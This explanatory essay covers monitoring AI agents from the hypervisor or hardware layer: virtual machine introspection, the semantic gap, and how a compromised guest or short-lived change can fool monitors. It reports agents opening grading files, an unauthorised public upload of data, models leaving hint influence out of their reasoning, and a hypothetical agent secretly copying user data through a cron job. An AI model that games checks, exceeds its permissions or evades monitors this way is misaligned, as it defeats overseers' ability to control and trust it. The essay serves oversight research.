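# What a monitor below an AI model can and cannot infer about intent

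## Watching a computer system from the layer beneath it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions on a computer, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries them out. Agents write code, manage files and administer servers, typically with the permissions of the person who started them. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so that person usually cannot predict what it will do. The result may also show little about how the agent reached it. A monitor is a program or device that records or checks what another system does.

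A monitor can sit inside an AI agent's own software or beneath it, in the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, or the hardware. Security researchers have worked on monitoring from beneath since the early 2000s, originally to watch ordinary operating systems that an intruder might have taken over. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to AI agents. A monitor beneath the agent can record in detail what the agent did, but whether that record also shows why the agent did it is a harder question.

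### The layers of a deployed agent

The hardware is the bottom layer. A hypervisor runs on it, which is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The operating system and programs inside a virtual machine are called its guest. The core of the operating system, the kernel, controls access to files, memory and the network. The agent program runs above the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a tool framework executes the model's choices and a control loop passes text between the model and the tools. The model is the top layer.

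| Layer | What a monitor there can record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The numbers the network computes while it processes text | An activation, the value of one unit in the network at one step |
| Agent program | Requests, replies and the model's use of tools | A tool call, such as an instruction to run a command |
| Operating system | What each program asks the kernel to do | A system call, such as the one that opens a file |
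| Hypervisor | The guest's memory, processor state and devices | A network connection passing through the virtual network card |
| Hardware | Memory contents, whatever software is running | A copy of a memory page, a small fixed-size block of memory |

Hardware monitors have mostly stayed in the laboratory. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, describes Copilot, a circuit board that plugged into the monitored machine and copied its memory. It sent the copy to a second computer, which checked that the kernel's code had not changed. Other prototypes listened on the connection between processor and memory and caught individual writes as they happened. A copy of memory is not enough by itself, because one of the processor's registers holds the starting point for working out which physical locations belong to which program.

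The hypervisor can read that register as well as the memory. Cloud companies already run agents on hypervisors. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes a service that gives each user session its own small virtual machine. When the session ends, the service destroys the machine and wipes its memory, so anyone who wants evidence from that layer has to collect it while the agent is running.

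One layer up, a program must ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or reach the network, and each request is a system call. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find and fix a bug. It might produce an `openat2` call when it reads a source file and an `execve` call when it starts a compiler. The agent program keeps a record in its own terms. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this record in the company's hosted agents as a log of every model call, tool call and result, to which the software can add entries without changing earlier ones.

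The layers need not all run on the same machine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that one agent may run its own model locally, which takes powerful hardware, while another runs on an ordinary laptop and calls a remote model over the internet. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that deliberately runs the model and its control loop separately from the sandbox, the environment where the agent's commands take effect. The control loop sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets back a string of text. A monitor beneath that sandbox is below the layer where the agent acts but not below the model, so it could read every byte of the sandbox's memory without finding any of the model's activations.

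### Why watch from below

Garfinkel and Rosenblum turned to the hypervisor because of a dilemma about where to place a security monitor, which they described in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). A monitor inside a computer can observe the software there in detail, but an intruder who takes over the computer can block its view or make it report misleading data. A monitor on the network is much harder to attack, but activity inside the computer then has to be inferred from traffic.

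Their answer was virtual machine introspection, which means working out what a guest is doing by reading its memory and processor state from outside it. It relies on three properties of a hypervisor. The first is isolation, meaning that software in a virtual machine cannot alter software outside it. The second is inspection, meaning that the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's whole state. The third is interposition, meaning that certain operations, such as privileged instructions, pass through the hypervisor, which can block them or notify the monitor. If the monitor crashes, the hypervisor can also pause the guest until the monitor is running again, whereas a monitor that depends on the guest's operating system cannot pause that operating system.

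AI agents bring the old problem back in a new form, because the usual account of what an agent did comes from the agent's own software. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, gives an audit log that the agent can rewrite as its example of a forgeable safeguard. Even an honest log has holes. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, note that when an agent runs a helper script, its log shows one command and none of the files that the script opens or the computers that it contacts. They recorded system calls and network traffic from outside the agent instead, on 77 tasks that agents attempted three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agents did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and opened the files used for grading in 7%. The test results gave no hint of either. (The recordings establish that an agent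 opened the grading files. Whether it was after the answers or came across them while looking through a folder is another matter.)

The other reason for going down a layer is that a hypervisor is smaller than an operating system. It has a narrower job, so it needs less code, and less code usually means fewer mistakes for an attacker to exploit. Jain and colleagues counted 0.50 million lines of code in version 4.4 of Xen, a widely used hypervisor, and 12.01 million in version 3.13.5 of the Linux kernel. From January 2006 to March 2014, they found 24 reported vulnerabilities across all versions of Xen and 903 across all versions of Linux. These figures are old, and the number of reported flaws depends partly on how many people look for them, and Linux had far more users. Still, a 24-fold difference in code and a nearly 38-fold difference in reported flaws explain why researchers preferred to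 trust the hypervisor.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum anticipated the objection that a hypervisor looks small only because it leaves out services such as file storage and networking, which logging and administration still need. They replied that those services run in a separate virtual machine, which limits the damage from a break-in there. They also conceded that each monitoring feature added to a hypervisor could introduce a bug into the layer that everything else relies on.

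A monitor beneath the system still depends on assumptions. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a tool that tracks which files an agent's processes touch, explicitly assumes that the kernel and hardware are trustworthy at the start, that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges, and that the agent program may do anything. An operating-system monitor depends on the second assumption, which is much safer for an agent with an ordinary user account than for one with administrator rights. Moving the monitor into the hypervisor relaxes that assumption, but the data available there is further from files and programs and harder to interpret.

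### Effects, statements and internals

Evidence about an agent comes in three kinds. Effects are system activity: programs run, files changed and connections opened. Statements are text going into or out of the model, including the user's request, tool results and the model's replies. Internals are the model's activations and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns input into output.

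These kinds of evidence do not match the layers one for one. A user's request is a statement whether a monitor finds it in the agent program's log or in a page of memory underneath. Zheng and colleagues, for example, collect statements from the operating-system level by reading the text that passes between agent and model where the agent's machine encrypts or decrypts it. Inference depends on the content of the evidence, while the layer mostly determines how hard the evidence is to get and how far to trust it. A monitor outside the model's own representations has no access to internals, so it must use effects alone or effects and statements together.

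Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, that shows the difference. An agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, only because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A deliberate leak could have produced the same upload.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a model's internals because the model produces it during its computation, but anyone with access can read it like any other text, so it counts as a statement here. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) had the same difficulty when classifying ways to oversee AI systems in use. Ansari had earlier listed verification mechanisms for hardware, and had to add chain-of-thought monitoring as a new item because nothing in hardware corresponded to it.

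*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formally compares two kinds of monitor. A chain-of-thought monitor observes the prompt and the model's written reasoning. An activation monitor also observes the activations that contribute to the output. If both make the best possible use of what they observe, the activation monitor can be more accurate only to the extent that the activations contain information missing from the written reasoning about the property being monitored, such as whether the output is deceptive.

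Sometimes L does contain more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on models given misleading hints with their questions. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced a model, neither the written reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Reading only the answers missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning did acknowledge the hint. A monitor may also have no reasoning it can read. Bühler and colleagues mention that some providers return the reasoning encrypted, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses newer designs in which the model carries out intermediate steps as numbers and leaves no readable reasoning.

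### Two agents and one scheduled task

A small example shows how much depends on the kind of evidence. Linux computers keep lists of tasks to run at set times. A background program called cron goes through the lists every minute, according to Debian's manual, and starts whatever is due. Ubuntu's *How to back up using shell scripts* gives administrators this line to add to such a list:

`0 0 * * * bash /usr/local/bin/backup.sh`

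The first two fields give the minute and the hour, and the asterisks mean every day, so cron starts the script at midnight. The script packs a set of folders, including users' home folders, into an archive and stores it on another machine over the network. Administrators routinely run backups like this. Intruders also use cron. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists sixteen malicious programs, groups and campaigns that have used it, many of them to keep their code running on a machine they had broken into.

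Suppose two agents, A and B, work on identical computers. A's user asks for a nightly backup, and A adds the line above. B's user asks it to free up some disk space. B does so, but also adds the same line, with the same script and destination, to keep a copy of the data for its own purposes.

| Layer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and hypervisor | Changed memory pages and disk blocks; network traffic to the archive each midnight | The same |
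| Operating system | A `write` call that changes the task list; an `execve` call that starts the script each midnight | The same |
| Agent program | The tool call that edits the list; a request for a nightly backup | The same tool call; a request to free up disk space |
| Model | Activations while handling the backup request | Activations while handling the disk-space request |

A's and B's edits produce the same system calls, both when they are made and every night afterward, apart from incidental details such as times and process numbers. A detection rule cannot tell the edits apart either, so if A's sets off an alarm, B's does too. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Cron Job Abuse for Persistence and Execution* (2025) recommends watching for these same two calls on Linux, and for signs such as an edit by a user without administrator rights or by an unusual parent program.

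B's full record is longer because B also deleted files to free up space. An analyst might notice that a nightly copy has little to do with that job, but only by learning what the job was from the request, which is a statement. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says of this same file, the task list, that whether a change to it is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, bars vendors from claiming that a product meets it if the product has only a monitor in the kernel, because such a monitor can block actions that are always forbidden but cannot judge whether a permitted action fits what the user wanted.

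Adding the request helps but does not settle what B intended. It shows that B's user never asked for a copy, but B might have set up the backup as a precaution before deleting files, which would make it merely overzealous. B's written reasoning might give its real purpose, a different one, or none. If agents with different aims can make the same system calls, what can a monitor establish about an agent from its activity alone, and what more would it need to infer anything about the agent's aim?

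## Rebuilding processes and files from raw memory

When agent A or agent B adds the backup line to the task list, a monitor in the hypervisor finds only changed bytes in memory and on disk. It has to work out that those bytes belong to a file, which file, and which process changed it.

Peter Chen and Brian Noble, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, drew attention to this problem in 2001. They called the difference between the low-level data a monitor can read and the high-level facts it is meant to establish the semantic gap. Chen and Noble wanted to move operating systems into virtual machines so that security services could run underneath them. Some of those services would not have to bridge the gap. For example, a hypervisor can record enough to replay everything a virtual machine did without identifying any files. But to build a service that checks files for tampering,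 developers have to include information about how the operating system arranges files on a disk.

Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum introduced the term virtual machine introspection and built a system, Livewire, to demonstrate it. They illustrated the semantic gap with a check on sshd, a program that handles remote logins. A hypervisor can fetch any page of memory or any disk block, but to check whether an intruder has altered sshd's code, a monitor needs to locate the code in memory and identify which parts are on disk instead. Livewire got this information from a modified version of crash, a tool for examining the memory of a failed Linux kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum realised that reading a running kernel's memory from outside is much the same. Once crash had translated the bytes into processes and files, the security checks themselves were short. Three of the four periodic checks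 took fewer than 50 lines of Python each.

### What a hypervisor has to work with

Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015), in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, compared the data available to a hypervisor with the information that an analyst usually wants. Part of their comparison looks like this:

| Data the hypervisor can read | Information the analyst wants |
|---|---|
| Physical memory | Variables, their types and how they connect |
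| Disk data | The file system and its files |
| Hardware events | Which interrupt or error occurred |
| Input and output data | Network packets and what they contain |
| Switches between tasks (some hypervisors only) | Which process is running |

The last row depends on the kind of hypervisor. Xen and KVM run the guest's code directly on the processor and regain control only at certain events, such as an interrupt (a signal that a device needs attention), so a monitor gets a series of snapshots. QEMU can instead translate the guest's instructions one by one, which lets a monitor follow every step but makes the guest much slower.

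### From bytes to a list of processes

Suppose that cron starts the backup script at midnight and a monitor in the hypervisor has to list the processes (running programs). Linux records each process in a `task_struct`, a block of memory with a fixed layout. In Linux 3.10, according to Jain and colleagues, this record had more than 50 fields. They include the process's number and name, and many of the others are pointers, which are the memory addresses of further records.

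The monitor first pauses the guest or copies its memory, so that nothing changes while it reads. It then has to translate the guest's pointers, which are virtual addresses, into locations in physical memory. The processor does this for running software with a set of tables, and one of its registers holds the location of the top table. A monitor outside the guest has to repeat the translation itself. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Arm processors that works through four levels of tables to find each address's location in what the guest treats as physical memory. It then does one more translation to find the location in the machine's real memory.

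Next, the monitor has to find one process record to start from. Linux's process list begins with a record named `init_task`, and the kernel's symbol table gives its address. Many kernels now load at a random address each time they start, so the monitor also has to work out how far the kernel has moved. RealmEye avoids this step by reading a register that holds the address of the current process's record while an Arm Linux kernel is running.

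The monitor uses the layout to interpret the bytes in the record. For example, the layout might place the process number 1,256 bytes from the start and the name 1,848 bytes from the start, though the real distances vary between kernel builds. At 1,256 bytes, the monitor finds `1a 09 00 00`. The processor stores the lowest-value byte first, so this is the hexadecimal number 91a, or 2330. At 1,848 bytes, it finds `62 61 73 68 00`, the character codes for "bash" followed by a zero that marks the end. Process 2330 is therefore bash, the program that runs the backup script. If the distances in the layout were one byte too large, the monitor would read a wrong number and the name "ash", which is also a real program.

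Each record also has a pointer to the link field inside the next record. To find where that record starts, the monitor subtracts the field's offset within the record from the pointer, then applies the layout again. It repeats this until it arrives back where it began, which completes the list.

The work grows in step with the number of processes, and Qu and colleagues measured how much. RealmEye translates five addresses for each process, and a translation takes 4,523 processor cycles, mostly for reading one entry at each of the four levels. For 50 processes, that predicts 50 × 5 × 4,523 = 1,130,750 cycles. The measured figure was 1,161,396, less than 3% higher. (They used a simulator that leaves out the processor's caches, so the numbers show relative cost and not time on a real machine.)

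Other fields in the record give the user account, the command line and the priority of the process. Further pointers lead to its open files. Jain and colleagues describe a tool, Ramparser, that also recovers network connections and kernel modules, which are code that an administrator can add to a running kernel. Reading a file's contents from the disk also requires knowing the file system's format. Bauman and colleagues point out that this is much harder if the format is private or the guest encrypts its disk.

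Some of the memory may also be missing, because an operating system moves pages to disk when it runs short of memory. Windows does this even with the kernel's own memory, but Linux does not. In 2015, Bauman and colleagues knew of no system that handled the missing pages entirely from outside the guest.

A list of processes is only a small part of what a kernel keeps in memory. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 structures of 231 types in a typical running Linux kernel, including only the core structures for scheduling, memory management and input/output. In the systems they surveyed, searching a snapshot of kernel memory for structures took from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. Some systems follow pointers from known starting points. They may read less memory this way, but pointers can be out of date or form loops. Other systems read memory from end to end and can also find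 structures that nothing points to.

A search can also go wrong because of its timing. To add a process to the list, the kernel changes several pointers one after another, which leaves them briefly inconsistent. A monitor that reads memory during the change may mistake a normal update for tampering. Jain and colleagues mention two remedies in use. A monitor can wait to see whether the inconsistency persists, or take its snapshot only when no processor is partway through such a change.

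### Where the layout comes from

Methods of introspection differ mainly in how they obtain the layout of the guest's structures. Bauman and colleagues analysed 64 systems published between 2003 and 2014. In 33 of them, people had worked out the layout by hand. An expert studies the kernel's source code or documentation, notes where each field is, and writes a program to match. The work is tedious rather than difficult, but it has to be repeated whenever the layout changes. When Jain and colleagues wrote, a new version of Linux came out every two or three months, and fixes to older versions came out as often as every few weeks. Any of these releases could rearrange a structure, and so could a different compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code.

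Livewire avoided most of this work because the crash tool reads the layout from debugging information. This requires a guest kernel built with that information, and few people run such kernels in everyday use. Only 5 of the 64 systems took this approach.

Eight systems analysed the kernel's source code automatically. KOP, for example, works out what types of structure exist and what type each pointer leads to. It then follows pointers from known addresses in a memory snapshot to map the kernel's data. This requires the source code, which does not always settle what a pointer leads to. Linux may keep a record of a discarded directory entry after reusing the memory that the record points to. The kernel's code never follows such a pointer, but a monitor that isn't programmed with this unwritten rule will follow it and misread whatever is there. A later system, MAS, added checks for invalid pointers.

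Researchers can also use a clean copy of the guest to derive rules that a genuine structure should satisfy. They run programs on the copy and observe which values appear in each field. The monitor then searches the watched guest's memory for data that fits the rules. In some projects, researchers changed the fields of a clean kernel to see which changes made it crash. This gave them rules that an intruder cannot break without crashing the machine. A search with such rules should find every genuine structure, though it may also match unrelated data. Both methods assume that the watched guest behaves like the copy.

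Twelve of the 64 systems put code inside the guest, where processes and files are already available by name. This avoids the semantic gap but gives up some of the isolation that led researchers to put monitors outside the guest. A hypervisor can prevent other software from altering the code, but the code still relies on the guest's kernel to run it and give it accurate information, which a compromised kernel might not do.

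### Borrowing the guest's own tools

An operating system comes with programs that list processes, files and connections, such as `ps` for processes on Linux. Two projects found ways to reuse these programs from outside, so nobody had to describe the structures.

Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues observed in *Virtuoso* (2011) that the need for detailed knowledge of the guest's inner workings had held back the adoption of introspection. Bauman and colleagues describe Virtuoso's method in three phases. First, an expert runs a program such as `ps` several times in a clean guest while Virtuoso records the instructions that the processor executes. Virtuoso then removes instructions that don't contribute to the answer, such as those that allocate memory. Finally, it turns the rest into a program that runs outside the guest and produces the same information. Because the new program contains only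 recorded instructions, it lacks the code it needs if the watched guest is in a state that calls for a different part of `ps`.

A year later, Fu and Lin's *Space Traveling across VM* presented VMST, which needs no training. The code of `ps` is the same on two computers with the same software, and only the data it works on differs. VMST therefore runs a trusted copy of the guest's operating system in a second virtual machine. When someone runs `ps` there, VMST redirects its reads of kernel data to the memory of the watched guest. `ps` then lists the watched guest's processes, using code that an intruder in that guest could not have altered.

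The hard part is deciding which reads to redirect. Fu and Lin give the example of a tiny program that prints its own process number. It makes 27 system calls, most of which load libraries and prepare memory, and only one gets the number. VMST has to redirect the data for that call and leave the others alone. It must also leave alone any interrupt that arrives during the call, and the kernel's stack, which stores where to return after each function. If VMST took the stack from the watched guest, the kernel would crash. When the program writes to redirected data, VMST makes a private copy of the page, so the guest stays unchanged.

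Fu and Lin tried 15 standard tools and compared the results with what the same tools printed inside the guest. Eight outputs differed slightly, which they attributed to timing. For example, `ps` lists itself when it runs inside the guest, but it was no longer running when they took the snapshot. They also tested 20 versions of the Linux kernel. VMST worked unchanged on versions from 2.6.20 onward, and older ones needed 53 extra lines of code.

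This redirection is slow. Jain and colleagues report a slowdown of 9.3 to 500 times, but the two figures come from different kinds of programs. Standard tools took 9.3 times as long on average, with `ps` at about 20 times and `lsof`, which lists open files, at about 30. The 500 comes from two small kernel modules that Fu and Lin wrote themselves. These normally finish almost instantly, so they still run quickly when slowed by a large multiple, and one of them listed every process in 0.06 seconds. Fu and Lin consider the 500 an overestimate. Even a 9.3-fold slowdown is still a concern for a cloud company that wants to watch thousands of guests continuously.

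In *HYBRID-BRIDGE* (2014), Saberi, Fu and Lin called this slowness a serious obstacle to real-time monitoring in the cloud. They combined VMST's redirection with training like Virtuoso's, and Bauman and colleagues report that the result was about ten times as fast as VMST. By then, Jain and colleagues regarded the engineering side of the semantic gap as largely solved, at least for guests that do not try to mislead the monitor.

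### Finding a change and stopping it

Most of these systems scan memory periodically. Jain and colleagues cite one that ran a 50-millisecond scan every five seconds, which slowed the guest by about 1% but left memory unchecked 99% of the time. Such a system will find an intruder's lasting changes up to five seconds late, and a change that the intruder reverses before the next scan may leave nothing to find. More frequent scans shorten the gaps between checks but slow the guest more, and even a prompt scan can only detect a change after it has happened. Jain and colleagues found that the usual response was to switch off the virtual machine and alert an administrator.

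To prevent a change to memory, the monitor has to intercept the write. The hypervisor can mark a page of memory as read-only. If software in the guest then tries to write to that page, the processor hands control to the hypervisor before any byte changes. Livewire used this method to protect the kernel's code and the table that directs each system call to the function that handles it. Neither should change while the kernel is running, so Livewire treated any attempt to modify them as an attack and halted the virtual machine. A related check stopped software from switching the network card into a mode that picks up other computers' traffic.

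This works well for data that should never change, but much of a kernel's data changes all the time. Protection applies to whole pages, and a kernel often stores fixed pointers on the same page as changing data, such as a file's size or modification time. Routine updates to that data then also interrupt the guest. A system called Lares had this problem, which slowed the guest considerably. A later system, HookSafe, moved the fixed pointers to their own pages, which required changes to the guest's kernel.

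Other rules concern several pieces of data at once. In a list where each record points both forward and back, the pointers should agree, but they cannot agree in the middle of an update. A monitor that checked each write separately would therefore raise false alarms, and intercepting every write to memory would also be far too slow.

These costs help explain why detection is much more common than prevention. Bauman and colleagues counted 55 systems that detect attacks and 12 that prevent them, with some doing both. The difference would matter for the nightly backup. If the backup is small, it might start and finish between two scans of memory, and then no list of processes would include it. The new line in the task list stays on disk, so a later check of the file could still find it. To stop the edit itself, a monitor would have to intercept the write and already have a rule against it.

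### When the hypervisor cannot read the guest

The methods described so far all need access to the guest's memory, and most get it from the hypervisor. In a newer kind of virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading it. This protects cloud customers who don't want to trust the company that runs the hardware, or who worry that someone has broken into its systems. AMD, Intel and Arm have each designed a version.

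Qu and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine, which can keep the model's weights and users' input from the cloud provider. The virtual machine still contains a full operating system with network services, and an intruder who gets in through them can tamper with the kernel or copy the weights. The encryption that shuts out the provider also prevents the owner from using the hypervisor to look for the intruder.

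Qu and colleagues describe a system called 00SEVen that gets around this on AMD processors. AMD's design allows several privilege levels within one virtual machine. 00SEVen runs its monitoring program at the highest level and the guest's kernel at a lower one, so the program can read the kernel's memory but the kernel cannot alter the program. Once the owner connects to the program remotely and supplies a symbol table for the kernel, 00SEVen can list processes and check the system-call table.

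Arm's design has no such levels inside the virtual machine. Underneath is a small layer of trusted software, the Realm Management Monitor, which manages confidential virtual machines and already has access to their memory and registers. RealmEye adds the introspection code to that layer. The hypervisor relays the owner's requests and the results, but it cannot read the results because they are encrypted. RealmEye can also schedule its own scans, so that a compromised hypervisor cannot warn an intruder that one is coming.

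Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye on Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit (malicious software that changes an operating system to conceal itself or other programs). Diamorphine hid a test process from `ps` in the guest, but RealmEye still listed the process's number and name. On a clean guest, RealmEye's process list matched the one from `ps` exactly. RealmEye also checked two entries in the system-call table that Diamorphine changes. It found that both pointed outside the kernel's own code once the rootkit was running, and it raised no false alarm before that.

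The test covers only one rootkit, Diamorphine, which is fairly easy for this method because it changes only what the guest's tools report and leaves the kernel's list of processes intact. The test also ran entirely on Arm's simulator, since nobody yet sells hardware with these features. To check the system-call table, RealmEye finds it by searching memory for a long run of pointers into the kernel's code. This search took about 192 million cycles, roughly 165 times as many as listing 50 processes. Qu and colleagues also had to extract the layout of the process record from the guest's kernel file beforehand, and may have to do so again for a new kernel. They knew of no published introspection system for Intel's version.

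### The facts that introspection recovers

A monitor can recover a guest's processes, open files, network connections and kernel modules from raw memory because programmers defined each of these in advance. Linux uses a number to manage each process, so the process record has a field for that number, and the source code fixes where the field is. The results are also easy to check. Fu and Lin compared the output of their borrowed tools with that of the same tools inside the guest, and Qu and colleagues did much the same with `ps`.

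The process record has no field for a process's purpose, because the kernel can run a program without that information. On both agents' computers, the midnight list would show bash, the files it is reading and a connection to the archive machine. Better knowledge of the kernel's structures would only add the same kinds of detail to both lists, such as the parent process or the exact start time.

A monitor that looked beyond the kernel might find the user's request. Bauman and colleagues describe a 2013 project, TZB, that located the points in a web browser's code where a hypervisor could observe what the browser was doing. A monitor that did the same with an agent program could recover the user's message from memory, word for word. The layout of the program's memory would show where the message begins and ends, but not whether the agent acted because of it.

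## When the watched system can shape the evidence

The monitors described so far could list a guest's processes correctly because the guest's kernel kept a correct list. A kernel normally keeps its list correct because it uses the same records to run its programs. But an intruder who controls the kernel can change those records, and researchers had moved the monitor out of the guest because they expected such intruders.

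Jain and colleagues made this contradiction the main finding of their 2014 survey. Every solution to the semantic gap that they examined relied on the assumption, often unstated, that the guest's operating system was benign. They thought this assumption was reasonable in many settings, but it undercut the purpose of these solutions, which was to rely on a small hypervisor instead of a large and vulnerable operating system.

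VMST, for example, runs a trusted copy of `ps` on the watched guest's data. An intruder can alter that data, so even the trusted `ps` can print a false process list.

### Two problems with one name

Jain and colleagues wrote that researchers had been using "semantic gap" for two different problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that turn raw memory into processes and files, assuming the guest is honest. The strong semantic gap is the security problem of getting correct answers from a guest that may mislead the monitor. They considered the weak gap largely solved and the strong gap still open.

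Jain and colleagues set a demanding standard for closing the strong gap. A solution had to learn what normal looks like without assuming that the guest was honest during that time, and it had to check any conclusions drawn from the guest's source code while the guest was running. They accepted starting with a weak attacker and working up to stronger ones, but they doubted that refining the existing tools would ever remove the need to trust the guest.

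A year later, Bauman and colleagues repeated the warning and asked designers to state their security assumptions clearly. They were somewhat more optimistic because they thought a monitor that reads raw memory directly could largely defend itself against false data. Work on the weak gap has also continued. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes traditional methods as dependent on handcrafted heuristics, static rules or manual analysis. The weak gap is therefore "solved" in the sense that working methods exist, but people still have to maintain them.

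RealmEye addresses part of the strong gap. Qu and colleagues designed it to give trustworthy results even when a rootkit fully controls the guest's kernel, so it reads memory and registers directly, without querying the guest's operating system. To check the system-call table, it starts from a processor register that, by their account, software in the guest cannot forge, so a false symbol table would not affect the check.

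However, RealmEye reads structures that the kernel maintains, and it depends on their having the usual layout. The one rootkit in the test left the kernel's process list intact, so the test does not show what RealmEye would report if the list were false. The same limit applies to *00SEVen* (2024), the earlier system for AMD processors. Both use new hardware to avoid relying on a trusted hypervisor. This changes who can read the guest's memory, but the kernel's records there can still be false.

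### What the tools assume about the guest

Tools that learn from a clean copy of a guest rely on the watched guest behaving like the copy. Jain and colleagues point to known malicious software that behaves differently when it detects analysis. A monitor could classify such a guest as normal because it looked normal during training. The copy may also be compromised. If the company that made the operating system had hidden a backdoor in it, the monitor would learn to treat the backdoor as expected behaviour.

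A monitor also relies on the guest's data structures keeping their meaning. For example, the same bytes in a process record must always hold the process number. Researchers have shown that a compromised kernel can change what the data at a given position means. The monitor would then report wrong numbers, names or connections as facts. Jain and colleagues note that most designs rule this out by assuming the kernel is benign.

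Another assumption is that the monitor has a rule for every regularity that matters. Linux has several hundred types of data structure, but many papers focus on a few, such as the process record. As defences improved, attackers have moved to less protected data. A monitor with no rule for that data would report the kernel as intact because every rule it had was satisfied.

Periodic scanning also depends on a violation lasting until the next scan. Both surveys report that short-lived attacks can escape such scans. The monitor would then register no violation. The risk is greater if the guest can predict when a scan will come.

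Finally, many tools rely on a single snapshot, although some rules concern a sequence of steps. One such rule is that every packet leaving the guest should come from a connection on the kernel's list. Jain and colleagues explain that a snapshot can contain a packet without a record of which process sent it, so a monitor could wrongly conclude that all the traffic came from listed connections.

All these tools also work only if the kernel's code hasn't changed since the tool was built. A hypervisor can enforce this by letting the kernel run only code on an approved list. The protection then depends on how well an administrator can judge each item on the list, such as a third-party driver.

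Most of these failures make a compromised guest look clean, so a report of tampering is usually better evidence than a report of no tampering.

### Facts that the hardware enforces

A monitor can reduce this dependence by using the guest's own records as little as possible. Litty (2010), in *Architectural Introspection and Applications*, proposed that a monitor should rely only on constraints from outside the guest. Some come from the hardware, such as the processor's rules for memory. A kernel that rearranges its process list still has to use the processor to run a program. Other constraints come from published standards, such as the format of program files, which compilers and operating systems both have to follow.

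Litty describes a system called Patagonix that uses this fact to identify every program running in a guest. The hypervisor first marks all of the guest's memory as non-executable. When the guest tries to run code from a page, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which pauses the guest. Patagonix then computes a hash of the page, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up in a database of known programs. The hypervisor then lets the page run but makes it read-only. If the guest later changes the page, it cannot run the page again until Patagonix has checked the new version.

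Patagonix recognises a process by the location of its page tables, which translate its memory addresses. The processor needs that location to run the process. Patagonix does not use the kernel's process numbers because an intruder could falsify them.

Operating systems legitimately change code as they load it, which complicates the comparison with the database. Windows, for instance, adjusts addresses inside a library's code if it loads the library at an unusual location. Patagonix reverses these adjustments before it compares the page with the original. Any other change leaves the page without a match.

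Patagonix therefore will not identify altered code as the legitimate program, and it reports unrecognised code as unknown. Litty calls such a monitor tamper-evident, meaning it either reports complete and accurate information or reports that its information is incomplete. This guarantee depends on the hypervisor being secure and the database being correct. If someone had listed a malicious program as legitimate, Patagonix would report it as legitimate.

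Patagonix covers only code that the processor runs directly. The nightly backup is a script, which bash reads as data and carries out, so Patagonix would report that bash was running but not which script it was running. Programs that generate code while they run pose a similar problem. Litty found two on Windows, including the program that logs users in, whose generated code had no published specification. Patagonix could identify these programs but not check the code they generated. It also does not detect attacks that make a legitimate program misuse code it already contains.

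Litty built a second tool to find out which files a process reads. It hashes blocks of data as they come off the virtual disk to find known files. When it finds one, the hypervisor blocks access to the page of memory that holds the data, so the processor interrupts the first process that tries to use it. On an honest guest, this tool could report that bash had read `backup.sh`.

Patagonix and the file tool both depend on the same kind of interruption by the processor, but they draw different conclusions from it. Patagonix reports the event that caused the interruption, an attempt to run code on a page. The file tool has to infer that the process running at that moment requested the file, which is true only if the operating system moves data in the usual way. On a dishonest guest, the file tool could miss the read or attribute it to the wrong process, as Litty acknowledges.

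Litty notes that relying on hardware makes the approach more robust but less flexible, because it can monitor only events that the hardware already signals.

### Contradictions between two accounts

A false record can be useful if the monitor has a true one to compare it with. In one mode, Patagonix compares the programs it detects with those the guest's operating system lists. A program that is running but missing from the list suggests that something is hiding it. A program that is listed but not running also matters, since an intruder might want an administrator to believe that a virus scanner is still running after it has stopped.

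*VMM-based Hidden Process Detection and Identification using Lycosid* (Jones, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2008) developed this idea into a statistical test. (VMM stands for virtual machine monitor, another name for a hypervisor.) Lycosid compares two counts of the guest's processes. The guest supplies one through an ordinary tool such as `ps`. The other comes from *Antfarm* (2006), an earlier system by the same researchers. From the hypervisor, Antfarm infers when processes start and end by watching the guest create and destroy address spaces, the separate ranges of memory that an operating system gives to each process. Antfarm needs no knowledge of the kernel's data structures, so the same version works on Windows and Linux.

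On a busy computer, the two counts often differ innocently because processes start and stop between one count and the other. Lycosid therefore takes a pair of counts about once a second and keeps up to 600 pairs. About once a minute, it tests whether the trusted count tends to be higher than the guest's. It raises an alarm only if differences this large would turn up by chance less than twice in a million tests. At one test a minute, this threshold allows about one false alarm a year.

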